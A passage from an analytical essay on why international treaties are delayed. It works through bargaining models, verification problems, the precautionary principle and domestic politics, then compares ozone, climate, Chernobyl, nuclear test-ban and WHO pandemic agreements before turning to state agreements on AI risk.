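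Using several forums can also speed up agreement, as it did for the Arms Trade Treaty. Martin and colleagues cite the political economist Elinor Ostrom's argument for acting on climate change at many levels at once, and an experiment in which local sub-goals produced more cooperation than a single global goal. This approach suits dangers that each partial success reduces, because a city that cuts its emissions helps even if the next city does nothing. It suits virus research less well, because an accident in one laboratory outside every forum's rules could still start a pandemic.

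## Delay without bias: bargaining, rivalry and domestic politics

Like free-riding, several other causes of delay require no error of judgement. Governments that all want a treaty may hold out for different versions of it. They may also expect to know more later, lack the votes they need at home, or fear that a rival will cheat.

### Holding out for better terms

Economists model holding out as a war of attrition, a contest in which both sides keep losing something until one gives in. Suppose two states both want a treaty but prefer different versions. Getting its own version rather than the other's is worth D to each state. Each year without a treaty leaves a state worse off by k than a year under the other's version would. Neither state knows when the other will give in.

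If the other side concedes at a yearly rate λ, waiting a little longer brings an expected gain of λD a year and costs k a year. A state is willing to leave its moment of surrender to chance only if the two are equal, so each side must concede at the rate k/D. The treaty arrives as soon as either gives in, which happens at twice that rate. The expected delay is therefore

D/(2k)

or five years if D is 10 and k is 1. There is a 37 per cent chance that the states still have no treaty after five years, and a 14 per cent chance after ten.

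On average, neither side gains from the contest. Each has an even chance of winning 10, which is worth 5, and expects to lose 5 through delay. Both would do better to toss a coin on the first day, but under the consent rule the loser of the toss could refuse to sign and start waiting again.

Alesina and Drazen (1991), in *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, used this model to explain why countries tolerate ruinous deficits and inflation that everyone knows must end. In the 1989 working-paper version, two groups agree that taxes have to rise, but whichever gives in first pays the larger share. Each knows how badly it suffers from inflation, but not how badly the other does. As time passes without a surrender, each learns that its opponent suffers less than it might have hoped, until one concludes that it would do better to give in. If the groups had to share the tax equally, they would agree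 at once, and the more unequal the shares, the longer the expected delay.

In France, for example, Raymond Poincaré's successful programme of 1926 closely resembled the one that had failed in 1924. This is unsurprising in a war of attrition, where one side eventually accepts terms it once refused, after suffering losses from the delay. Alesina and Drazen reject explanations based on irrationality, because these would require some countries to be more irrational than others.

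*Who Adjusts and When?* (Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi, 2006), a later study guided by the same model, found that countries are more likely to stabilise in a crisis, when a new government takes office, and when the executive faces fewer constraints. The finding about crises fits a war of attrition and present bias equally well, because a crisis raises both k and the loss from another year's delay. The finding about new governments is better evidence for a war of attrition, because present bias alone would not predict it.

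Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, applied the war of attrition to agreements between states. He pointed out that the prize, D, depends on how long the agreement will last. Suppose one version of a treaty is worth 1 more to a state each year than the other. If the treaty has a 10 per cent chance of ending each year, the advantage lasts ten years on average and D is 10. If the chance is 5 per cent, D is 20, and the expected delay doubles from five years to ten. Governments that expect to live with the terms for decades therefore have good reason to hold out for better ones. Caring more about the future also makes the prize larger and so lengthens the delay.

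This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if impatience caused the delay. It also suggests that we can tell a holdout from a biased government by how it responds when the other side gives way. A holdout will sign once it gets the terms it wants. A government with status quo bias may still find the change unwelcome, and a present-biased one may still prefer to start paying next year.

Fearon supports the argument with a rough comparison. States expect border settlements to be permanent, and they often leave border disputes unsettled for decades, as Russia and Japan have done over the Kuril Islands. By contrast, they routinely agree on short-lived matters such as joint intervention in currency markets. But borders also arouse stronger feelings than exchange rates, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of how long an agreement lasts.

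Another limit of the model is that it allows only two versions of the treaty, whereas real negotiators can often agree on something in between. If states can make any offer and know how much each loses by waiting, standard bargaining theory predicts immediate agreement. If those losses are private, some models predict a quick deal and others a long standoff, because a state proves that it can hold out by enduring the delay. Even the two-version game has solutions in which one side gives in at once. In Fearon's own example, with D at 10 and k at 5, the states have a 63 per cent chance of agreeing within a year even in the slowest solution.

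For a distant danger, though, k may be much lower. If a state loses only 0.2 for each year without a treaty, the expected delay with the same prize is 25 years. Governments would then hold out longest when the danger seems remote, which may be when prevention is cheapest.

### Rivals who might cheat

Agreeing on terms does little good if the parties expect each other to break them. The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two rival states, A and B, agree to ban a weapon, and each must decide whether to keep to the ban or secretly build the weapon. The first number in each cell is A's pay-off and the second is B's.

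| | B keeps the ban | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the ban | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A builds | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the ban, A gets 5 by building and 3 by keeping it. If B builds, A gets 1 by building and 0 by keeping the ban. Building is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both build and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had kept the ban. A state that keeps the ban alone in this game is exposed to an armed rival, whereas if others were free-riding it would only bear more than its share of the burden.

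Repetition can change the result. Suppose the states make this choice every year, and each threatens to build forever once it catches the other building. A cheat gains 2 a year until its rival finds out and loses 2 a year from then on. If δ is the yearly discount fraction used earlier and discovery takes n years, keeping the ban is worthwhile when

δⁿ ≥ 1/2

With δ at 0.9, the ban holds if each side can discover cheating within six years, but not if discovery takes seven. Verification therefore works partly by shortening the time in which a cheater can benefit before the other side retaliates. Inspectors do not have to prevent every violation, as long as they find violations soon enough for the threat of retaliation to deter cheating.

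For repeated dealings to deter cheating, retaliation must also remain possible. Fearon notes that in a civil war, a faction that breaks a settlement and seizes power may leave its opponents too weak to respond. A weapon or technology that gave its owner a decisive lead would create the same problem between states. The prospect of future dealings would then not deter cheating, and verification would have to detect the violation before the state finished building the weapon or technology.

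Patience makes a treaty easier to enforce because patient governments have more to fear from future retaliation. But it also makes them bargain harder over the terms. Fearon's main argument is that the conditions that make a treaty enforceable can therefore also delay it.

States can reject inspections because inspectors would also see their military or industrial secrets. Suppose each state loses s a year from this exposure. Keeping the ban is then worth 3 − s a year, and if s is greater than 2, both states prefer an open arms race. Each might sincerely want the ban and want it checked, yet still reject the only available way of checking it.

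Disputes over inspections slowed arms control during the Cold War. American governments in the 1950s said that arms control was unenforceable without inspections on Soviet soil, and Soviet leaders suspected that the inspectors would spy. When the American diplomat Averell Harriman denied this, Nikita Khrushchev compared the inspectors to a mouse in a room with cheese. The two governments bargained for six years over a complete ban on nuclear tests, but could not agree on the number of inspections or how to conduct them. In 1963 they settled for a ban that left out underground tests, because each could detect the other's atmospheric tests from outside. Satellites later let them count missiles without entering each other's territory, which made possible serious bargaining over SALT I, the first strategic arms agreement, signed in 1972.

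This sequence helps to separate mistrust from status quo bias. A government that was only attached to its freedom to build missiles would have stayed just as attached after satellites arrived. If a government starts negotiating after a new way to check compliance without giving away many secrets becomes available, mistrust was probably a large part of the obstacle. The inference is weaker when several years pass between the two, as they did here, because relations between the rivals may also have changed.

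Fearon doubts that verification was the main obstacle in the 1950s. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, wrote in 1955 that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this advantage for little in return. Fearon interprets this as a decision to hold out in the expectation that the Soviet Union would give in first. In the same year Dulles backed Open Skies, a proposal to let each side photograph the other from the air. He saw it as a way to deflect public pressure for arms control, not as a step towards it. Later, American military leaders often complained that SALT I would be hard to monitor when they really disliked its terms. A stated worry about verification is therefore weak evidence by itself that verification is the real obstacle. The evidence is stronger if the worry disappears when somebody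 offers an adequate method of checking.

The historical record may also understate how much verification matters. Governments that expect any agreement on a danger to be unenforceable have no reason to bargain seriously, so they may sign something vague or not meet at all. Researchers who study actual negotiations will then find mostly disputes over terms, because serious talks never began in the cases where fear of cheating was decisive. Fearon calls this a selection effect. Silence about a danger is therefore not necessarily a sign of diffusion of responsibility. Internal government papers could show which explanation is right, since officials who feared cheating will have discussed how a rival might evade a ban, while officials who assumed that others would act may hardly have discussed the danger.

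### Waiting to learn more

A government can also delay because it does not yet know whether the danger is real. Suppose a treaty costs c, which nobody can recover later. The government thinks that the danger is real with probability p and expects to find out within a year. Signing now costs c for certain. Waiting costs nothing if the danger turns out to be imaginary. If it is real, the government pays c a year later and also suffers h, the harm done by the delay. The expected cost of waiting is p(c + h), so signing now is better only if

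h > c(1 − p)/p

If c is 10 and p is 50 per cent, the government should wait unless the year's delay would cause more than 10 units of harm. If p is 10 per cent, that threshold rises to 90.

If the harm is irreversible, signing now can be better than waiting, because h then includes everything that the delay puts permanently out of reach. The government should sign now if it thinks a year's delay has even about a 0.1 per cent chance of allowing a catastrophe with a harm of 10,000. Waiting is also pointless if the government will learn nothing new before the harm becomes apparent.

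Measures that states can easily undo are worth adopting on weaker evidence than measures that are hard to undo. If the government could recover half of c on learning that the danger was imaginary, then with p at one half it should sign once h exceeded 5, instead of 10.

The condition for signing has the same form as the one for a present-biased government, with p in place of β. An unbiased government that puts the probability of the danger at 0.5 will therefore wait in the same circumstances as a biased one with β at 0.5, and an observer cannot tell them apart on any single date. But a government that is really waiting for information can say what it needs to know, will usually pay for the research, and will decide when the result arrives, whereas a present-biased government will put the decision off again.

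International law addresses these cases through the precautionary principle. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Small island states had pressed this argument in the climate talks. For them, conclusive proof would have been the harm itself. As Vanuatu's ambassador said at the talks in 1991, "The proof, we fear, will kill us."

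Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the precautionary principle already obliges states to regulate AI, because many experts think the technology might cause human extinction and nobody can rule it out. They note that treaties and courts have extended the principle from the environment to public health, chemicals and biotechnology. They also invoke the right to life, which requires governments to protect people from foreseeable threats as well as not to kill them. The UN Human Rights Committee and regional courts have applied this duty to dangers that had not yet materialised, and it includes regulating private companies. Druzin and colleagues also cite a ruling by the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea that "prudence and caution" required Ireland and the United Kingdom to exchange information about the risks of a nuclear plant.

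If they are right, a state that does nothing about AI would be breaking an existing duty, whereas the consent rule implies that it is free to do nothing unless it has agreed to act.

The legal claim is contested, as Druzin and colleagues acknowledge. A trade panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of international law. Some lawyers apply precaution only to the environment, and others think it allows states to act but does not require them to. The human rights cases mostly concern pollution, or hazards such as a reservoir above a town, which are better understood than the dangers of future AI systems. The argument for a duty to investigate the risk and cooperate over it seems stronger than the argument for a duty to adopt any particular restriction.

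Even if states had a clear duty to act, they would still have to bargain over what to do. Druzin and colleagues deliberately leave open what form regulation should take. Their argument removes one excuse for delay, but it does not settle whose companies should bear the cost or who should inspect them.

The main objection to acting early is that the first rules may be the wrong ones. The legal scholar John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues cite as an opponent, would postpone rules against existential risk from AI until regulators know more, because he considers the technology's benefits certain and its danger speculative. Cass Sunstein warns that a strong precautionary principle could forbid both action and inaction, since either may be dangerous. But he favours a wide margin of safety against potential catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability.

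McGinnis's objection is stronger for treaties than for domestic law, because a parliament can replace a bad statute, but a state that prefers a treaty's existing terms can usually refuse an amendment. It is a better argument against detailed, permanent rules than against acting at all. States could start with measures that would be useful under almost any later rules, such as reporting accidents and funding research, and set a review date for anything stricter.

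A treaty that expires after a few years might reduce the damage done by badly chosen terms and, by Fearon's argument, give states less reason to fight over them. But enforcement would be weaker, because a state has less to lose by cheating when the treaty will end soon. Negotiators would also have to return to the same quarrel each time it expires.

### Legislatures, industries and new governments

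Ministers who negotiate agreements often need the approval of people who want something different. The discussion so far has left this out by treating each state as a single actor with one set of interests. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators voting must approve a treaty, so if all 100 vote, 34 can block it. A treaty can therefore fail even though most senators support it, and foreign negotiators have to satisfy the reluctant minority as well as the president.

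In the test ban talks, American senators demanded on-site inspections for a complete ban, and the Soviet government rejected them. The limited ban avoided both objections, though Fearon reports that President Kennedy regarded it as only half a loaf. By contrast, the United States signed Kyoto, the 1997 climate agreement, on time, but Hafner-Burton and colleagues observe that it had no politically workable plan for making the deep cuts the agreement required. The date of the signature is therefore a poor guide to when the country was able to act.

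An unwilling legislature can make a government look attached to the status quo. If ratification is the obstacle, the government's demands in negotiations should match those of the legislators whose votes are in doubt, and should change when those legislators do. The government should also be more willing to accept similar rules in a form that doesn't need a vote. A president who preferred the old rules would have no reason to treat an agreement differently because it needed a vote.

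Legislatures can also speed up a negotiation by setting a deadline, but a deadline shortens a war of attrition only if the parties think it is real. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, the decisive concessions came in May 1967, shortly before the negotiating authority that Congress had given the president was due to expire. The American government had not asked for an extension, so the other parties could no longer hope to gain by waiting. In the later Uruguay Round, governments let such deadlines pass three times. The first of these was less believable than the 1967 deadline because the law already allowed for a two-year extension.

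Industries can block an agreement when its costs fall on a few companies and its benefits are spread across many people. Suppose a treaty would cost five companies $200 million each and be worth $20 to each of 100 million citizens. The citizens would gain $2 billion and the companies would lose $1 billion. Yet each company has good reason to spend millions on lobbying, while few citizens would spend an afternoon writing to a minister for $20. A government that listens to whoever contacts it may reject the treaty even if it understands the costs and benefits correctly.

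In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most capable AI models to assess and guard against catastrophic harm. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that the bill would discourage innovation, and Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, dismissed the dangers as speculative fiction. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, as Druzin and colleagues recount. This does not prove that lobbying caused the veto. But organised opposition of this kind can arise even where there is no treaty to bargain over, since California did not need any foreign government's consent.

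Lobbying is easy to confuse with present bias because the companies' losses usually come early and the public's gains come late. Compensating the companies would help distinguish the two. If taxpayers covered the companies' losses, the total cost and its timing would stay the same, so a present-biased government should still want to postpone the treaty, but a government that had been yielding to the companies should become willing to sign. If lobbying is causing the delay, countries without the affected industry should also join sooner, even if the treaty costs their governments just as much.

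Finally, a new government may abandon what the last one started. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order to set standards for AI development, and the Trump administration revoked it. An executive order is easier to cancel than a treaty, but such reversals also affect negotiations. A foreign government has a reason to wait if it expects the next election to bring a friendlier partner, and may doubt that any promise will last if it expects a hostile one.

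A change of government can end a delay as well as cause one, as the study of budget reforms by Alesina and colleagues suggests. Comparing a government with its successor can help explain a delay when both face the same offer, with the same costs due at the same time. If the first government was merely putting off an immediate cost, its successor will be tempted to do so too. If policy instead changes within weeks of the handover, the delay probably had more to do with what the first government wanted, or whose votes it needed.

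## What fast and slow agreements on earlier crises show

Governments adopted two treaties within five months of the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986. They agreed in 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty, and five years later it is still not open for signature. Officials presumably had much the same biases in both periods, so bias can explain the difference in speed only if something made it stronger in the pandemic case.

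The table compares nine agreements. "Key states" are those without which a treaty would achieve little, and the European Community (later the European Union) counts as one state. The choices of key states and of the first warning are rough judgements.

| Agreement | First warning | Mandate or start of talks | Adopted | In force | Key states | Decision rule | Triggering event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
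| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1954 | Oct 1958 | Aug 1963 | Oct 1963 | 3 | All three had to agree | Cuban missile crisis, 1962 |
| Vienna Convention (ozone) | 1974 | May 1981 | Mar 1985 | Sept 1988 | About 5 | Consensus | None |
| Two nuclear-accident conventions | 1979 | May 1986 | Sept 1986 | Oct 1986, Feb 1987 | None indispensable | Consensus | Chernobyl, Apr 1986 |
| Montreal Protocol (ozone) | 1974 | Mar 1985 | Sept 1987 | Jan 1989 | About 5 | Consensus | Ozone hole reported, May 1985 |
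| UN climate convention | 1979 | Dec 1990 | May 1992 | Mar 1994 | About 10 | Consensus | None |
| Kyoto Protocol (climate) | 1979 | Apr 1995 | Dec 1997 | Feb 2005 | About 10 | Consensus | None |
| Paris Agreement (climate) | 1979 | Dec 2011 | Dec 2015 | Nov 2016 | About 10 | Consensus | None |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | 2011 | Dec 2021 | May 2025 | Not yet open for signature | Most states, since an outbreak can start anywhere | Consensus in the talks, though two-thirds could adopt | COVID-19, 2020 |

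The warnings were a 1954 American bomb test whose fallout sickened a Japanese fishing crew, 1974 research on the gases that destroy ozone, the 1979 Three Mile Island reactor accident, a 1979 US National Academy of Sciences report on carbon dioxide, and a 2011 WHO review that found the world ill-prepared for a severe pandemic.

Binding limits came into force about 15 years after the first warning for ozone and about 25 years after the first warning for climate. Negotiators finished the climate convention faster than the Montreal Protocol, taking 17 months from mandate to adoption rather than 30, but the convention set no binding limits on emissions.

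The number of governments involved doesn't explain the pace of agreement. Three states took almost five years to agree on the 1963 test ban, while the International Atomic Energy Agency, with more than a hundred members, took four months to produce the 1986 nuclear-accident conventions. These cases count against the idea that diffusion of responsibility slows negotiations, though diffusion may still delay the first proposal.

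The nuclear test ban is a good example of a shock leading a government to accept terms it had rejected. In August 1962 the United States and Britain proposed a ban that left out underground tests, and the Soviet Union rejected it. In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, negotiators in Moscow agreed on much the same terms in ten days. The crisis had made continued hostility look more dangerous, but the Soviet Union had also quarrelled with China in the meantime, which gave it another reason to improve relations with the West.

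### Ozone and climate

CFCs were the standard gases in spray cans, refrigerators and foam in 1974, when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Ozone shields people from ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and when treaty talks began it wanted other countries to do the same. The European Community instead proposed a cap on production capacity that its companies were not close to reaching.

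Each side wanted a rule it already met. Attachment to familiar rules would explain these positions, but so would a wish to make the other side bear the cost. They could not agree, and the 1985 Vienna Convention committed its members to little more than doing research and sharing information.

Thirty months after the Vienna conference, many of the same governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve their use of CFCs over about a decade. British scientists had reported the ozone hole two months after the conference, but researchers had not yet established that CFCs caused it when governments adopted the protocol. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the hole had little influence on the talks, though it is the usual explanation for the agreement. The hole may still have mattered indirectly, by making voters and ministers more worried about ozone.

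Industry had also changed its position. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer, indicated that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. American producers expected new rules at home and preferred a treaty that would bind their foreign competitors too. It helped that the few companies that made most of the world's CFCs were also well placed to sell the substitutes. I think industry's shift mattered more than the ozone hole, but the two came so close together that it is hard to be sure.

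Free-riding on the Montreal Protocol was less tempting than usual. American government analysts estimated that the United States would gain far more from fewer skin cancers than it would spend on substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, even if it acted alone. Poorer countries had less reason to hurry. The protocol gave them ten extra years to comply, but China and India joined only after its members agreed in 1990 to create a fund to help poorer countries pay for the switch.

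Climate negotiators copied the design of the ozone agreements, starting with a framework convention and setting limits in a later protocol. In 1997 they had no equivalent of DuPont's substitutes for CFCs, because fossil fuels powered almost the whole economy.

Present bias is a poor explanation for the US rejection of the Kyoto Protocol. The protocol's targets applied to 2008–2012, and having much of the cost a decade away should have made them easier for a present-biased government to accept. The US Senate had nevertheless voted 95 to 0 against joining any agreement that set limits for rich countries alone or would seriously harm the American economy. The senators objected to who would pay, and President Bush rejected the protocol in 2001.

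The United States' decision not to ratify the Kyoto Protocol gave Russia a veto. The protocol could enter into force only once industrialised countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions had ratified it, and without the United States the others could not reach that figure unless Russia joined. Russia behaved as one would expect of a holdout, ratifying in late 2004, a few months after the European Union agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

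The Paris Agreement had a similar threshold, 55 states with 55 per cent of world emissions, and met it in less than eleven months. Under Paris each government chooses its own target, so negotiators did not have to settle how to divide the burden. President Obama could also join without a Senate vote, and cheaper solar and wind power probably helped. But letting governments choose their own targets also let them promise too little, and their first pledges together fell well short of the agreement's temperature goal.

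### Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced nothing for two days, until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. In May the board of the UN-linked International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) called for two treaties. Government experts drafted them in about four weeks that summer, and governments adopted them on 26 September. One requires a state to promptly notify others of an accident that could spread dangerous radiation across a border, and the other organises emergency help.

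The experts could work from guidelines on both subjects that the IAEA had drawn up after the Three Mile Island accident and published in 1984 and 1985. Governments had left those guidelines voluntary, but they made similar rules binding within months of the Chernobyl disaster. This is the best evidence in the table that a shock can speed up law, because the danger, the agency and most of the proposed terms were the same before and after.

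The terms were also unusually easy to accept. Reporting an accident is a small burden, and no industry had to close. One state's promise to report is useful to its neighbours whether or not distant countries promise the same, so no state could delay the treaties by refusing to join. Each treaty needed only three states to enter into force. Even the Soviet Union, which had the most reason to be embarrassed, had proposed an early-warning system in May.

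Governments took much longer to agree on how to run reactors safely. They adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, and it entered into force in 1996, ten years after the Chernobyl accident. It relies mainly on countries reviewing one another's safety reports and has no penalties for states that fall short. The same accident prompted all three treaties, so the difference in speed must have come largely from what they required of states.

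### The pandemic agreement

COVID-19 was a far larger shock than Chernobyl. It caused more than 7 million confirmed deaths, and the true number is probably more than twice that (Villarreal, Gross and Phelan, *The Proposed Pandemic Agreement*). At a special session that ended on 1 December 2021, WHO's members agreed to negotiate a new instrument and set a deadline of May 2024.

The negotiators missed the deadline, mainly because they could not agree on who would pay and who would benefit. Villarreal and colleagues identify three especially difficult subjects, including money to help poorer countries carry out their duties and "One Health", an approach that treats human, animal and environmental health together. Brazil and some others feared that richer economies would use One Health to justify barriers against their farm exports.

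The remaining subject was the pathogen access and benefit-sharing system, known as PABS. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and manufacturers using them would provide some of the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. Poorer countries had a recent reason to insist on these benefits, because by September 2021 fewer than 3 per cent of people in low-income states had received a COVID-19 vaccine dose, against almost 60 per cent in high-income states (Yamin, Grogan and Villarreal, *International Pandemic Lawmaking*, 2021).

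The negotiators of the WHO pandemic agreement worked on the principle that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed", which WHO recorded in the unfinished draft of May 2024. This lets a state offer a concession on one article without being bound by it if the rest of the talks go badly. But one dispute can also hold up articles on which everyone agrees.

By the final day of talks in April 2025, the only dispute left was technology transfer, meaning how far companies must share their knowledge of how to make medicines. Some countries wanted transfers to be strictly voluntary and others wanted stronger duties, according to the Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025). Negotiators worked for more than 24 hours straight and settled the text just before 2 a.m. on 16 April.

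The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but governments had left the details of the pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) system to an annex. States cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts that annex (WHO, 2025). It will then need 60 ratifications to enter into force (CIDRAP, *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*).

The Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing was due in May 2026, but that month members asked for up to another year (Africa Global Village, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*, 2026). A ninth meeting ended on 13 November 2026 with members again promising to finish by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). The co-chairs reported progress on both access and benefits, and three more rounds are due between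 January and March (Boursorama, *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies*, 2026).

The 2003 tobacco convention entered into force 21 months after it was adopted, and it needed only 40 ratifications. If the pandemic agreement also takes 21 months from May 2027, it will bind its first members in early 2029, about nine years after COVID-19 began.

Much of the dispute is about whether manufacturers must commit to sharing benefits before they can use pathogen samples and genetic sequences. Once a sequence is public, a company can use it without the country that supplied it, so that country has little left to bargain with. According to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, developed countries favoured anonymous access to sequences, which would make it hard to know who owed anything in return. The African countries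 proposed that samples and data stay with countries or regions. Cullinan (2026) explained in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* that a manufacturer would have to accept an access agreement and sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO before using them.

Some governments think manufacturers will be able to get the sequences anyway. Pakistan, speaking for its region in November, replied that finding data somewhere is not the same as having timely, lawful and traceable access to it, and that countries will share quickly when they "can see what comes back". Both arguments are reasonable, and each side seems to understand its own interests. Restrictions could slow vaccine research in an emergency, while open access could leave the countries that supply samples waiting for vaccines again.

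### What van Aaken and Broude advised

In 2021, before the mandate was agreed, van Aaken and Broude suggested in *International Pandemic Lawmaking* how behavioural research could help. They proposed that governments consider soft law alongside a treaty or instead of one, reward cooperation rather than rely on punishment, pay attention to whether states must opt in or opt out, and decide whether each rule is a minimum, a maximum or both.

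Governments chose a binding pandemic treaty over soft law, although the WHO constitution also lets the World Health Assembly adopt recommendations, which need no ratification. The Assembly had done this in 1981 with its code on marketing breast-milk substitutes, which Villarreal and colleagues recall was meant to be binding but became a recommendation when too few members supported a binding code. A recommendation on pandemics could have taken effect in 2025, but it would not have given poorer countries an enforceable claim to vaccines, their main reason for negotiating.

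The advice on rewards is closest to what governments adopted. Van Aaken and Broude proposed guaranteeing assistance and medical supplies to countries that report outbreaks promptly, because a reward is a stronger incentive than the threat of symbolic punishment. Under the agreement, manufacturers that take part in PABS are to give WHO rapid access to 20 per cent of the relevant products as they make them, CIDRAP reported.

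However, under the proposals Villarreal and colleagues describe, these supplies would go where the health risk and need were greatest. A country that reported nothing could therefore receive as much as one that reported at once. This can be defended as fair, but it weakens the incentive that van Aaken and Broude had in mind. The behavioural advice also made cooperation more attractive to one group of states by requiring another group to pay for the reward, and negotiators have been arguing about that funding ever since.

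In a version published the next year, *Health as a Global Public Good needs International Pandemic Lawmaking*, van Aaken and Broude (2022) added the idea of a framework convention whose protocols would bind every member that did not opt out on joining. They accepted that this might change what governments were willing to put in the protocols. Governments instead made PABS an annex that has to be ready before anyone can sign, so a state cannot accept the easy parts now and leave the hard one for later. This helps African negotiators, who might never get PABS once the rest was in force, but it also means that the hardest dispute delays everything else.

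WHO's other response to COVID-19 did use an opt-out. In June 2024, members amended WHO's existing rules on outbreaks, the International Health Regulations, and the amendments took effect for most members in September 2025. This is a useful comparison with the pandemic agreement because the same organisation was responding to the same event. It doesn't isolate the effect of the opt-out, though, since the amendments also avoided the fight over sharing vaccines.

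Van Aaken and Broude also warned that states may treat a minimum standard as all they need to do, and that a country vaccinating its own people very thoroughly can leave too little vaccine for others. They therefore suggested considering upper limits as well. WHO cannot impose such limits under the agreement, which rules out any authority for it to direct national policy or require states to take particular measures, according to IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement*.

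States could not agree on a legal framework even at the start of the pandemic, when nobody knew which countries would suffer most. Van Aaken and Broude thought this pointed to a behavioural cause. I am less convinced. Governments already knew which countries had drug companies and the money to buy vaccines early, so they could make a good guess about who would gain from a duty to share.

### Do crises produce law?

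International lawyers often say that crises drive changes in international law. Just Security's *Crisis as Catalyst* (2025) begins with the claim that crisis has always shaped it. In the political scientist John Kingdon's more precise account of domestic policy, a "window" for change opens when people are paying attention to a problem, somebody has a workable solution ready, and the politics are favourable. A crisis mostly helps with the first of these conditions, by drawing attention to the problem.

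Chernobyl fits this well, since the IAEA's guidelines were ready and few governments had a reason to object. Alesina and colleagues' finding that countries are more likely to fix their budgets in a crisis is also consistent with it. After COVID-19 there was plenty of attention, but no agreed way to share vaccines.

The war of attrition described earlier suggests another reason why a shock may fail to bring agreement. The expected delay was D/(2k), or five years with a prize D of 10 and a yearly loss k of 1. If a disaster raises k to 5, the delay falls to one year. But governments may also learn from the disaster how much the terms matter, and if that raises D to 50, the expected delay is five years again. If memories of the disaster then fade and k returns to 1 while D stays at 50, the delay becomes 25 years. These numbers are invented, but the pandemic talks seem to follow the pattern, because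 COVID-19 made every government more aware of what a guaranteed share of vaccines would be worth.

Attention does seem to have faded. Villarreal and colleagues warned that political support could wane if governments postponed difficult matters, and that elections and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza were making agreement harder. Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, written for Third World Network, a group that campaigns for developing countries, that a few delegations said after the eighth meeting on the annex, in September 2026, that there was no reason to rush, given the stakes. These delegations may have wanted to get the details right, but it is hard to imagine anyone saying this in 2021. Villarreal and colleagues suggest regular meetings of a treaty's members as one way to keep governments working between pandemics.

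Another objection is that governments write rules for the disaster they have just had. The Chernobyl conventions dealt with late notification and emergency help, both visible problems in 1986, and left reactor safety for later. Villarreal and colleagues point out that rules built around emergencies can also neglect diseases that kill hundreds of thousands of people in poorer countries every year without threatening a new pandemic. Yamin and colleagues likewise call a focus on "crisis" unhelpful, because institutions must work in normal times to cope with extreme stress.

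The broadest criticism is that thinking in terms of crises narrows the law. In *International Law*, an article first published in 2002, Charlesworth (2025) argues that lawyers "revel in a good crisis" and neglect lasting injustices. Her example is NATO's bombing of Serbia in 1999 over its treatment of Kosovo's Albanians. Lawyers debated whether the bombing was legal as if the facts were settled, although people disputed how serious the abuses had been and whether the peace talks were genuine. Her evidence concerns what scholars write about, so it bears only indirectly on treaties.

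In *Warming to Crisis*, Broude (2014) applies Charlesworth's idea to climate change and reaches a more mixed conclusion. He argues that constant pressure for urgent action led to acrimony between states, denial among important groups, and weak global agreements. But it also made other approaches legitimate, including action by single states, smaller groups and local authorities. He concludes that the agenda of climate law "broadened, not narrowed". Both parts of his argument are plausible, although disputes over who should pay could have weakened the global agreements whatever language people used.

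### Limits of the comparison

Nine agreements on five dangers are too few to separate causes that tend to occur together. In the ozone talks, substitutes were cheap, producers were few and domestic benefits were large, and no case in the table has only one of these features. The cases are also not independent, because climate negotiators copied the ozone treaties.

Governments also tend to settle the easier problems first. Atmospheric nuclear tests were easier to detect than underground ones, and reporting an accident was easier to accept than changing how a reactor is run. Negotiators may therefore reach a treaty quickly mainly because they chose a modest goal.

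The table also leaves out talks that failed. States spent more than six years negotiating a protocol to check compliance with the ban on biological weapons, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. The Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus, agreed in 1995 to negotiate a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons, but it still has no treaty. Most of the treaties in the table needed no intrusive inspections, so adding these cases would probably make verification look more important.

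The cases also leave out shocks that led to no binding rules. Three Mile Island led to voluntary guidelines but no treaty, and the 2009 influenza pandemic led to a warning that governments mostly ignored. To measure how often shocks lead to binding rules, a researcher would have to choose disasters without regard to what followed, then count how many led to such rules.

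## What states have and have not agreed on AI risk

Between November 2023 and December 2026, governments issued several joint statements on AI, opened one treaty for signature and set up two UN bodies. None of these stops a company or a state from building a more dangerous system. The treaty is about human rights, and the statements on frontier AI (the most capable systems at the time) are not legally binding.

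| Date | Step | Who joined | Binding? | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | No | Named directly |
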